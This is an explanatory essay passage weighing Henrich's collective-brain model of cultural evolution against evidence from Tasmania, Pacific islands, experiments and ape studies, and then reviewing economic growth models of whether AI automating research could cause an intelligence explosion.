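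Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, which is reasonable when comparing islands. But the formula can also be used to compare brains, because *α* depends on the learner as well as on the skill. Reducing *α* by one *β* has the same effect as multiplying the population by e, or about 2.7. If one species copied a skill with an *α*/*β* ratio of 7 and another with a ratio of 10, the first would need 616 learners to keep it and the second about 12,400. The model is famous for showing the importance of population, but it also implies that a moderate improvement in learning can have the same effect as a twentyfold increase in population.

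*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) objects that the model works only if some people are implausibly skilled. This worry is reasonable, because with 616 learners the formula requires the best one to be about five standard deviations above the average, whereas on an ordinary bell curve the best of 616 is only about three above it. Krist Vaesen, a critic of the model, tried the ordinary curve and found that population size still mattered, though somewhat less.

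### What Tasmania lost

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

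Some of the difference seems to result from loss. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which is consistent with the model.

A cool, wet climate doesn't explain the pattern well. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder, yet its people had bows, nets and sewn bark canoes. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

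Henrich estimates that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. After leaving out children, older people and those of the other sex, who did different work, he puts *N* at 800 to 1,000. With 1,000 learners, the formula predicts the loss of any skill whose ratio is above about 7.5. But nobody had measured the ratio for bone tools or nets, so the model shows that such losses were possible but not which skills would be lost.

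Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that the Tasmanian losses don't fit the population explanation. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than weaving a basket or building a canoe, and the Tasmanians went on doing both. If people lose their hardest skills first, the Tasmanians should have given up baskets and canoes before bone points.

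Even the quality of the Tasmanians' canoes is disputed. Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming in cold water, but Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. Henrich also lists fishing among the lost skills, because fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, but an archaeologist has suggested that these bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished. That is true, but if they never fished, fishing is not an example of a population losing a skill.

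*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, leaves Tasmania for a separate paper and says that little in the theory depends on it. That is probably their best position. Tasmania's small toolkit fits its small, isolated population, but the one well-documented loss fits the model poorly.

*The Cultural Niche* (2011), by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich, describes a better example of loss, from Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of the Polar Inuit, a small and isolated group in the north-west. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fish spears. They lived without these tools, all of which would have been very useful, for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and showed them how to make them. The survivors' innate ability can't have collapsed in the 1820s and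 recovered in the 1860s. The group lost the skills because the people who had them died.

The same people are also a problem for the model, because they numbered a few hundred at most and yet kept these skills until the epidemic. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* makes a similar point about other Arctic hunters, who kept some very complicated tools in groups of that size. According to the formula, a group with 300 learners can keep only skills with a ratio below about 6.3. Perhaps kayaks are easier to copy than they look, or Arctic groups usually learned from their neighbours too.

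### Islands, farmers and foragers

The strongest field evidence for Henrich's argument comes from the Pacific. Michelle Kline and Boyd collected accounts of the fishing equipment that ten island societies used at about the time of early European contact. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that islands with small populations had less complicated equipment. Kline and Boyd measured complexity by counting working parts. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counts as 16.

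Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people and five and a half times as many kinds of tool, so a tenfold increase in population went with roughly a doubling of the toolkit. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia had with 1,500 people. The sample also has only ten societies, and Hawaii is so much larger than the others that it strongly affects the result.

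Vaesen and colleagues looked for studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and found eight. Two of these, the Pacific study and a study of small farming societies, supported population size. In the farming study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in the total number of parts. The risk of running out of food explained none of the remaining variation.

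The other six did not support it. In four of them, mainly on hunter-gatherers, toolkits were related only to the risk of running out of food. Where a failed hunt could mean starvation, people made more specialised tools. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* also favours this explanation for hunter-gatherers, since extra parts usually make a tool work better and the benefit is greatest where failure does the most harm.

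Henrich and colleagues reply that several of these studies used the same or very similar data, and that all of them measured the wrong population. Hunter-gatherers visit, marry into and trade with neighbouring groups, so a census of one group doesn't count everyone whose tools its members can copy. Islands are a better test because the sea limits contact. This defence is fair, and may explain why the theory fits the farmers and islanders but not the hunter-gatherers. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, since supporters can attribute almost any negative result to uncounted contacts.

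The two sides also disagree about whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people in most small societies seem to learn mainly from their parents, and that in simulations where everyone does so, population size has no effect. Henrich had already extended his formula to cover this by multiplying the change in skill by *p*, the fraction of the time that learners copy the best person rather than a parent. A smaller *p* makes the skill improve or decay more slowly, but the critical population stays the same for any *p* above zero.

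So both results are correct, and the dispute is about whether *p* is zero, which it almost certainly isn't. The Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most of their skills from a parent, but the same study found that boys learned elephant hunting from great hunters. The Aka had also recently taken up the crossbow, and its first users can't have learned to use it from their parents.

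Specialisation raises an objection that is harder to answer. People in a larger society can specialise, and a full-time blacksmith gets far more practice than someone who also has to farm. Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two supportive studies allowed for this, so the link those studies found may have little to do with lucky copies. That would count against Henrich's explanation, but the cause would still be the size and organisation of the population rather than better brains.

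The number of people each learner can observe may matter more than the total population. *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution* uses another mathematical model, in which population size usually has little effect on how skilled people eventually become. The number of people in a learner's network and the accuracy of copying have larger effects. A larger population produces innovations faster, but this makes much difference only when innovations are very rare. If the model is right, a million people who each learn from ten others may eventually become no more skilled than ten thousand who do the same.

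### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments can hold ability fixed by assigning people to groups at random. In an experiment published in 2013 by Maxime Derex and colleagues, men played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a fishing net, which took more steps but earned more if made well. Over 15 rounds, players chose which to make, and they could see the scores of others in their group and choose one person to copy. In larger groups, the nets deteriorated less and improved more often. Larger groups were also more likely to keep making both tools, while small groups often stopped making the net.

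This is close to what Henrich's model predicts, and the players were not told to copy the best person. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment tested only whether groups could keep a technology they had been shown. None of them had to invent a more complex one.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result from an experiment in which chains of people built paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four people from the previous generation. The planes flew further over the generations when each person saw one earlier builder's work, but not when they saw the work of two or four. People in the larger groups had better planes available to copy, but they may have had too much to remember to pick out what made the best plane good. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one builder's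 work.

Henrich and colleagues mention similar experiments with knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles, in which larger groups did better. The task may explain the difference. Anyone can improve a paper plane by trial and error in a few minutes, so seeing more teachers helps little, whereas a difficult knot is nearly impossible to work out alone. In Henrich's terms, *α* is small for planes and large for knots, so his model predicts that population size will matter more for knots.

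Outside the laboratory, Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, the weavers' skills followed a Gumbel distribution, which partly answers the complaint about implausible experts. Bell's estimates of *α* and *β* also suggested that weavers could easily lose the technique if their teachers weren't skilled enough. Tongan weavers had lost it once before, after European contact, and reconstructed it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

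### Whether anyone has to understand

If a population can improve a tool that none of its members understands, individual reasoning matters less. Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). They asked students to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by sliding the weights on its four spokes in or out. Moving all the weights inward makes the wheel easier to turn, while moving the right one outward gives it a better start.

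Each student had five tries and passed the last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next student in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains. But when the experimenters showed students pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, the last students in the chains answered no better than the first. In a second version, students could also pass on a written theory. This didn't help, because many of the theories covered only one of the two effects, and students who inherited such a theory stopped looking for the other.

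François Osiurak and colleagues challenged this in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did improve along with the wheels. They conclude that people use physical reasoning to make sense of what they inherit, and that this reasoning helps them improve it. But the faster wheels may instead have produced the understanding, because someone who inherits a good wheel has a better example to learn from.

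A study of real tools falls between the two. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza men in Tanzania, who hunt with bows they make themselves, how changes in design would affect a bow. The men understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. They evidently didn't need full understanding to make a good bow, but they weren't copying blindly. Partial understanding probably helps people decide which changes are worth trying, and the population keeps the ones that work.

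### Apes, monkeys and children

All these experiments used people, so they can't show how much depends on having a human brain. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The tests included physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, and social tasks, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution.

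| Group | Physical tests (% correct) | Social tests (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 | 74 |
| Chimpanzees | 68 | about 35 |
| Orangutans | 59 | about 35 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tests and did far better on the social ones. If human brains were simply better at everything from the start, the children should have led on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special abilities for learning from others, which then give children access to the rest of their culture's knowledge. The result supports the importance of brains, but specifically for social learning, which would reduce *α* in Henrich's model.

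The comparison isn't completely fair to the apes. The children had already spent two and a half years among people who talked to them, and the testers were human too. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave the same tests to apes that had grown up in close communication with people. These apes did better than other captive apes on the social tests, but not on the physical ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from upbringing. But in decades of work with apes raised among people, no ape has learned from people as a child does.

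Lewis Dean and colleagues tested accumulation more directly in 2012. They gave groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and after 53 hours none of the capuchins had. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours.

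The children told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and sometimes gave away the stickers they had won. Those who received more of this help got further. The apes and monkeys did almost none of this, even though they were also in groups, so adding more of them would probably not have produced a collective brain. In Henrich's model, a larger population helps only if its members can copy well enough, and chimpanzees seem to fall below that level for almost any skill with several steps.

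### Able people within one culture

Among people with access to the same knowledge, differences in individual cognition also affect who invents things. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s, gave children of about 13 a mathematics test meant for students finishing high school. For more than 25 years, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 1,586 of the children who scored in the top 1 per cent of their age group. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), they compared people with the same highest degree, because higher scorers might have achieved more only by staying in education longer. At each degree level, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to hold a patent or have published a scientific paper.

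This counts against the idea, which Chollet's remarks about people with exceptional IQs suggest, that extra ability stops mattering past a certain point. But a score at age 13 doesn't measure innate ability, since parents and schools have had years to affect it.

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, linked patents to tax records and school test scores. Children with high mathematics scores at about age eight were more likely to become inventors, but mostly if their families were rich. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to hold a patent as those from families below the median income, and early test scores explained less than a third of the difference. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular field were also more likely to patent in that field. Ability and contact with inventors both seem to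 be necessary.

Neither study shows how much faster a whole society would advance if its ablest members were even abler. When one person wins a patent, a slower rival may have been about to make the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Removing one inventor would often have delayed the discovery by only a few years. But such rivals are usually able people themselves, so the list doesn't show that a society could do without all its geniuses.

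Henrich's model also depends on exceptional people, because everyone in it learns from the most skilled person. In the model, these people are exceptional mainly through luck, but if people also differ in ability, a larger population will contain more very able people for everyone else to copy. So some of the benefit of a large population may come from the exceptional people in it.

### Culture and brains that enlarge each other

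Apes don't build up technology even when they have more company, and people who lose contact with others can lose theirs. But brains and culture may have caused each other's growth. Michael Muthukrishna, Michael Doebeli, Maciej Chudek and Henrich develop this idea in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), proposing that large brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal learns it alone or from others.

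Their simulation follows groups of individuals who inherit a brain size and a tendency to learn from others. A larger brain needs more energy, which raises its owner's risk of dying, but it can also hold more knowledge, which lowers that risk. Groups with more knowledge can support more members. If individuals learn mostly by themselves, brains grow until the added risk from more tissue cancels the benefit. If they can copy accurately and there is enough worth copying, a larger brain can take in what many others have learned. Larger brains then allow more culture, which in turn favors still larger brains.

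The process keeps reinforcing itself under a narrow range of conditions. Copying has to be accurate, the environment has to reward knowledge, and earlier individuals have to have learned enough by themselves to provide something to copy. The narrowness of these conditions may explain why only one surviving lineage went so far. Henrich and colleagues describe a version of the simulation that started with very little learning from others and gave individuals a second chance to improve by their own efforts. It still ended with individuals who relied heavily on copying, first from a parent and later from more successful individuals.

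The hypothesis predicts that primate species with larger brains will also live in larger groups, learn more from one another and take longer to mature. Muthukrishna and colleagues find these relationships in data on living primates, but other explanations predict some of them too. In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner built a rival model in which the difficulty of getting food accounted for most of the growth in human brains, with cooperation second. Their model also depended on learning remaining useful as brains grew, and they suggest that culture may be why it did.

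A more serious problem is that brains began growing rapidly about two million years ago, while Paige and Perreault find tools too complex for one person to invent only after about 600,000 years ago. Culture may have started the process through knowledge of plants or ways of preparing food, which leave no trace in stone, but nobody can check that. Culture also kept accumulating for another 300,000 years after brains stopped growing. Difficult births and the energy a still larger brain would need could have stopped the growth. DeSilva and colleagues propose that culture later made large brains less necessary, so the feedback between brains and culture need not always run in the same direction.

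Human progress needed both brains and culture, and if the hypothesis is even partly right, each also helped to produce the other. A small example with Henrich's formula shows why this makes the credit even harder to divide. Suppose 1,000 people practise a skill with a ratio of 8. Average skill falls by about 0.5*β* in each generation. A change in the brain then reduces the ratio to 7, and skill begins to rise by about 0.5*β*. The better tools feed more people, and when the population reaches 4,000, skill rises by about 1.9*β*. (Growth economists build models on a similar loop, in which, as Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe it, population and technology increase each other.)

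The total change is about 2.4*β* per generation, of which the brain directly supplied 1.0, or 42 per cent, and the larger population 1.4. But the population grew only because the new brain had turned decay into improvement, which suggests crediting brains with the whole change. If the new brain spread only because there was already a skill worth learning, as the hypothesis supposes, culture also deserves some of the credit.

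## What growth models say when machines do the research

Growth economists have a precise way to ask the question that Thorstad's fishing pond left open: how fast must research effort grow to make up for ideas becoming harder to find? Many of their models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is cognitive labour, the total mental work available for research, whether people or machines do it. The constant *δ* sets the overall pace.

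Most of the disagreement is about the two exponents. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually expect *λ* to be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. *φ* describes how existing technology affects the search for more. It is positive if old discoveries mostly help with new ones, as calculus helped physics, and negative if the shortage of easy ideas outweighs that help.

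Suppose *λ* is 1, *φ* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.02 and *A* starts at 1. If *L* stays at 1, the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = 0.02√*A*, and its solution is *A* = (1 + 0.01*t*)². Technology quadruples in 100 years, and its growth rate falls from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent.

Suppose instead that *L* always equals *A*, so that every improvement in technology increases cognitive labour in the same proportion. Then d*A*/d*t* = 0.02*A*^1.5, which gives *A* = 1/(1 − 0.01*t*)². At year 100 the denominator reaches zero and *A* becomes infinite. The table also shows a case between these two, in which *L* grows by 1 per cent a year regardless of technology.

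| Year | *A* if *L* stays at 1 | *A* if *L* grows 1% a year | *A* if *L* equals *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 75 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

All three cases start with growth of 2 per cent a year, so an observer in the first few years could hardly tell them apart.

Replacing *L* with *A* in the equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *δ* × *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1). This rate rises as technology improves if *λ* + *φ* is greater than 1, stays constant if the sum is 1, and falls if the sum is less than 1. Having machines do the research is therefore not enough for an explosion. If *φ* were −0.5 in the example, the sum would be 0.5, and *A* would reach only 4 after 100 years even though labour kept pace with technology.

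Nobody expects technology to become infinite. In the last column, *A* rises a hundredfold between years 90 and 99, and long before that a real economy would run short of energy, materials or time for experiments. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S. Ord argues that the equation could still be useful, because even if it fits for only a few years, capability may grow enormously in that time. But the equation can't be used to predict the level at which the S would flatten.

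### Population and ideas

For most of history, labour did rise with technology, because better tools fed more people and more people had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). According to Ord, Kremer found that population growth had accelerated over the last million years, with the growth rate roughly proportional to population size, and his equations gave the same kind of curve as the last column of the table. Kremer's assumption is stronger than Henrich's, because in Henrich's model each doubling of the population adds only a fixed amount to the rate of improvement.

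Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the Ice Age. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and people, also had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order, but there are only five regions, and they differed in other ways, such as which animals farmers could tame.

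In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson modeled two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth, separated by jumps to much faster rates.

| Period | Approximate doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 6 years |

The last figure is the rate his fitted curve was approaching, and another fit in the same paper gives 15 years. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about another 150-fold. If another jump of similar size followed, output would double every week or two. That forecast depends on only two earlier jumps, and the fit doesn't explain what caused either.

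Whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped in the past affects how much warning people might have before AI speeds it up. In Kremer's model, one process drives growth throughout, so people could see an acceleration coming. If Hanson is right, growth could look steady until shortly before it became a hundred times faster.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested the smooth version in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could alter all later growth, and fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the median projection, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast. The model also predicted faster growth in recent decades than actually occurred.

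Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), objects that the early data are too poor to support such curves. Most population figures from before about 1500 are rough guesses, and drawing a smooth line across a gap of several thousand years assumes that growth was smooth. He accepts that growth sped up greatly with industrialization but finds little good evidence that it accelerated steadily in the millennia before.

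His criticism is convincing. As with Morris's estimate for Roman Italy, changing one early number can reverse the order of two growth rates. The broad claim that growth is much faster now than 10,000 years ago still holds, but the early figures can't show whether growth sped up smoothly, and they are a poor basis for predicting the year of another acceleration.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

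Kremer's loop depends on better technology leading to more people. From the nineteenth century on, families in one country after another had fewer children as they became richer. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Technology kept improving, but population no longer grew in proportion.

When *L* grows at a steady rate, growth in *A* settles at that rate multiplied by *λ*/(1 − *φ*), as the middle column of the table shows. Economists who study AI often call this ratio the returns to research effort, or *r*. In the example *r* is 2, so labour growth of 1 per cent a year produces technology growth of 2 per cent a year. As long as *φ* is below 1, the condition for acceleration, *λ* + *φ* greater than 1, is the same as *r* greater than 1.

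The number of researchers grew faster than the population because a rising share of people went into research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimate that research effort in the United States rose more than twentyfold after the 1930s. Productivity grew no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. A country can't increase the share of its people in research forever. If its population also stops growing, it will eventually move toward the case in the first column, where technology improves more and more slowly.

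These figures allow a rough estimate of *r*. A twentyfold rise in research effort over about 80 years is nearly 4 per cent a year, and American productivity grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year, so *r* for the whole economy was below one half. For computer chips, research effort rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or 7 per cent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by roughly 35 per cent a year, so *r* was about 5.

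Thorstad's evidence about chip research is therefore compatible with a very high *r*. The equation would predict an explosion if chips had designed their own successors without help, which they could not do. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by spending, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as thinking.

### Machines in place of people

A company that wants more machine researchers can buy more chips or make its software more efficient. AI could therefore let advances in technology increase the supply of cognitive labour again, as they did until birth rates fell, and much faster than they ever did before.

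MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends lasted until it matched the human total. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. They support the tenfold figure with the fall in the price of running a model, from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later.

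They conclude that AI labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human labour, based on increases of 2,400 per cent a year for AI and about 4 per cent for humans. The ratio is closer to 80 if we compare doubling times, which are 11 weeks for AI labour and about 18 years for human labour. If people and machines each supplied half of all research effort, a year of growth at these rates would make the total about 13 times as large.

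Both parts of the estimate are uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect improvements in training to slow over the next decade. Prices have fallen for work that older models could already do, but research may need the newest and most expensive models. Genewein and colleagues note that competition also pushed prices down. They estimate that effective computing power (hardware adjusted for better software) grows about tenfold a year, as hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient.

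Research also may not speed up in proportion to labour. If *λ* is 0.5, a 25-fold increase in labour makes research only five times as fast at first, and if *λ* is 0.2, slightly less than twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to gain most, and fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, to gain less.

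### Whether each doubling would come sooner

The loop could close first in AI research, because a company can use a better model to develop the next one almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

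They first estimate how much labour a company would have if AI systems became as good as expert researchers at today's running costs. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the largest AI companies employ. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

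What happens next depends on *r*. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, *λ* is 1.40 and 1 − *φ* is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before:

2^−(1.40 − 1.01) = 0.76

If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

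The estimates are too uncertain to establish this. The 90 per cent intervals for *r* run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The average *λ* is also suspiciously high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would increase progress 2.6-fold, although Chan and colleagues expect researchers to get in one another's way. If we set *λ* to 1 and keep *r* at its average of about 1.4, the time to a tenfold speed-up rises only from 17 months to about 23, so the result depends mainly on *r*.

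A more serious reason to doubt the estimate of *r* is that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from faster computers. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people who published papers in a field, and computing power grew very quickly during the same years. If faster computers did account for some of the progress, a million machine researchers sharing a fixed stock of computers would achieve less than the estimate suggests. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but also point out that the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the true value higher.

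Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs. Nobody has shown whether they have to. Small experiments have predicted the results of much larger ones in some cases, but some methods, including the transformer, bring large gains only at large scale.

Scarce data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs could also slow the loop. A large run can take three months or more, and better researchers don't shorten it unless they find a more efficient way to train. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with an explosion but doesn't show that one is coming.

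### How long each round takes

Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord focuses on the length of each step, which he calls the generation time. Jones's equation leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately starts to produce further gains.

In the earlier example, where *L* equals *A*, *A* reaches infinity at year 100. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of each round, *A* reaches about 500 at year 100 with one-year rounds and about 23 with ten-year rounds.

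Ord proves that *A* can't become infinite in a finite time if rounds have a minimum length above zero, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount, however large. *A* can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit. In Yudkowsky's example of chip designers who run on their own chips, the rounds shrink this fast because each doubling takes half as long as the last.

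Ord thinks real rounds of improvement will stop getting shorter. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and better training methods take months. An AI might rewrite its harness (the software that gives it tools and organises its steps) in seconds, but he doubts it could improve much this way without also changing the model.

Ord therefore expects several phases. Progress starts at its present exponential rate and speeds up as machines take over research and shorten the rounds. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits. This growth could still be faster than anything in history. Ord's result rules out infinity, which few people expected, but it puts no useful limit on how short the rounds could become or how much progress each could add.

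He also observes that many of these models use *A* to measure efficiency. When *A* doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. That would be an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, more like a larger human population than a better human brain. These models may therefore underestimate what would happen if machines also became more able. They can't show how much a better mind would achieve, which is Yudkowsky's question.

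### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether today's AI improves AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score.

Their estimate has three parts:

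- They take *r* to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- For progress to sustain itself when *r* is 1, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scored one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had increased its total research effort by 15 per cent.

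The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and the acceleration would not sustain itself.

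The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it is self-reported. It also covers only the work of employees, and research needs computers too. Both points suggest that the true return is below 9 per cent.

But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If nearly all of the gain had come in the last eight, a doubling of efficiency would already more than double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to between 13 and 8 per cent with *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, the range Chan and colleagues use, although the two groups define effort differently. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the authors describe their estimate as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended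 acceleration.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be only a short spurt, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. If AI could improve only the processes that use half of the computing power in training, overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, especially where a computer can check the results. They also describe a slower loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This could relieve some of the shortages.

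Anthropic's figures show that automation can increase substantially without a comparable change in the pace of progress. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up its work but can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's measure, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. However, the company has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress.

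These two findings are compatible. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, all of the work would go only about a third faster. AI also helps people with the other three-quarters, so the real gain could be larger.

Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the improvement it had observed with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast.

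In the research equation, *λ* is about 0.19 if it takes 40 times as much labour to double the pace, and about 0.43 if it takes five times as much. Both are far below the average of 1.40 used in the 17-month calculation, and with 1 − *φ* close to 1, both would make *r* less than one half, so the loop would fade. Part of the difference is that Anthropic and Redwood Research are considering faster work by existing staff, with little time to add computers, whereas the historical estimates come from years in which computing power also grew quickly. Machine researchers would be more numerous as well as faster, and might eventually be better. But if computing power explains most of the difference, automating the researchers will speed up progress much less than the historical estimates suggest.

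An experiment could help settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, or at least ask managers what they would expect to happen. They also want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that, for now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

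## How much AI progress comes from models, and how much from tools and teams

AI researchers can test the effects of models and tools separately by giving one model two different sets of tools, or by giving two models the same set. Nobody can rerun human history with only brains or only tools changed.

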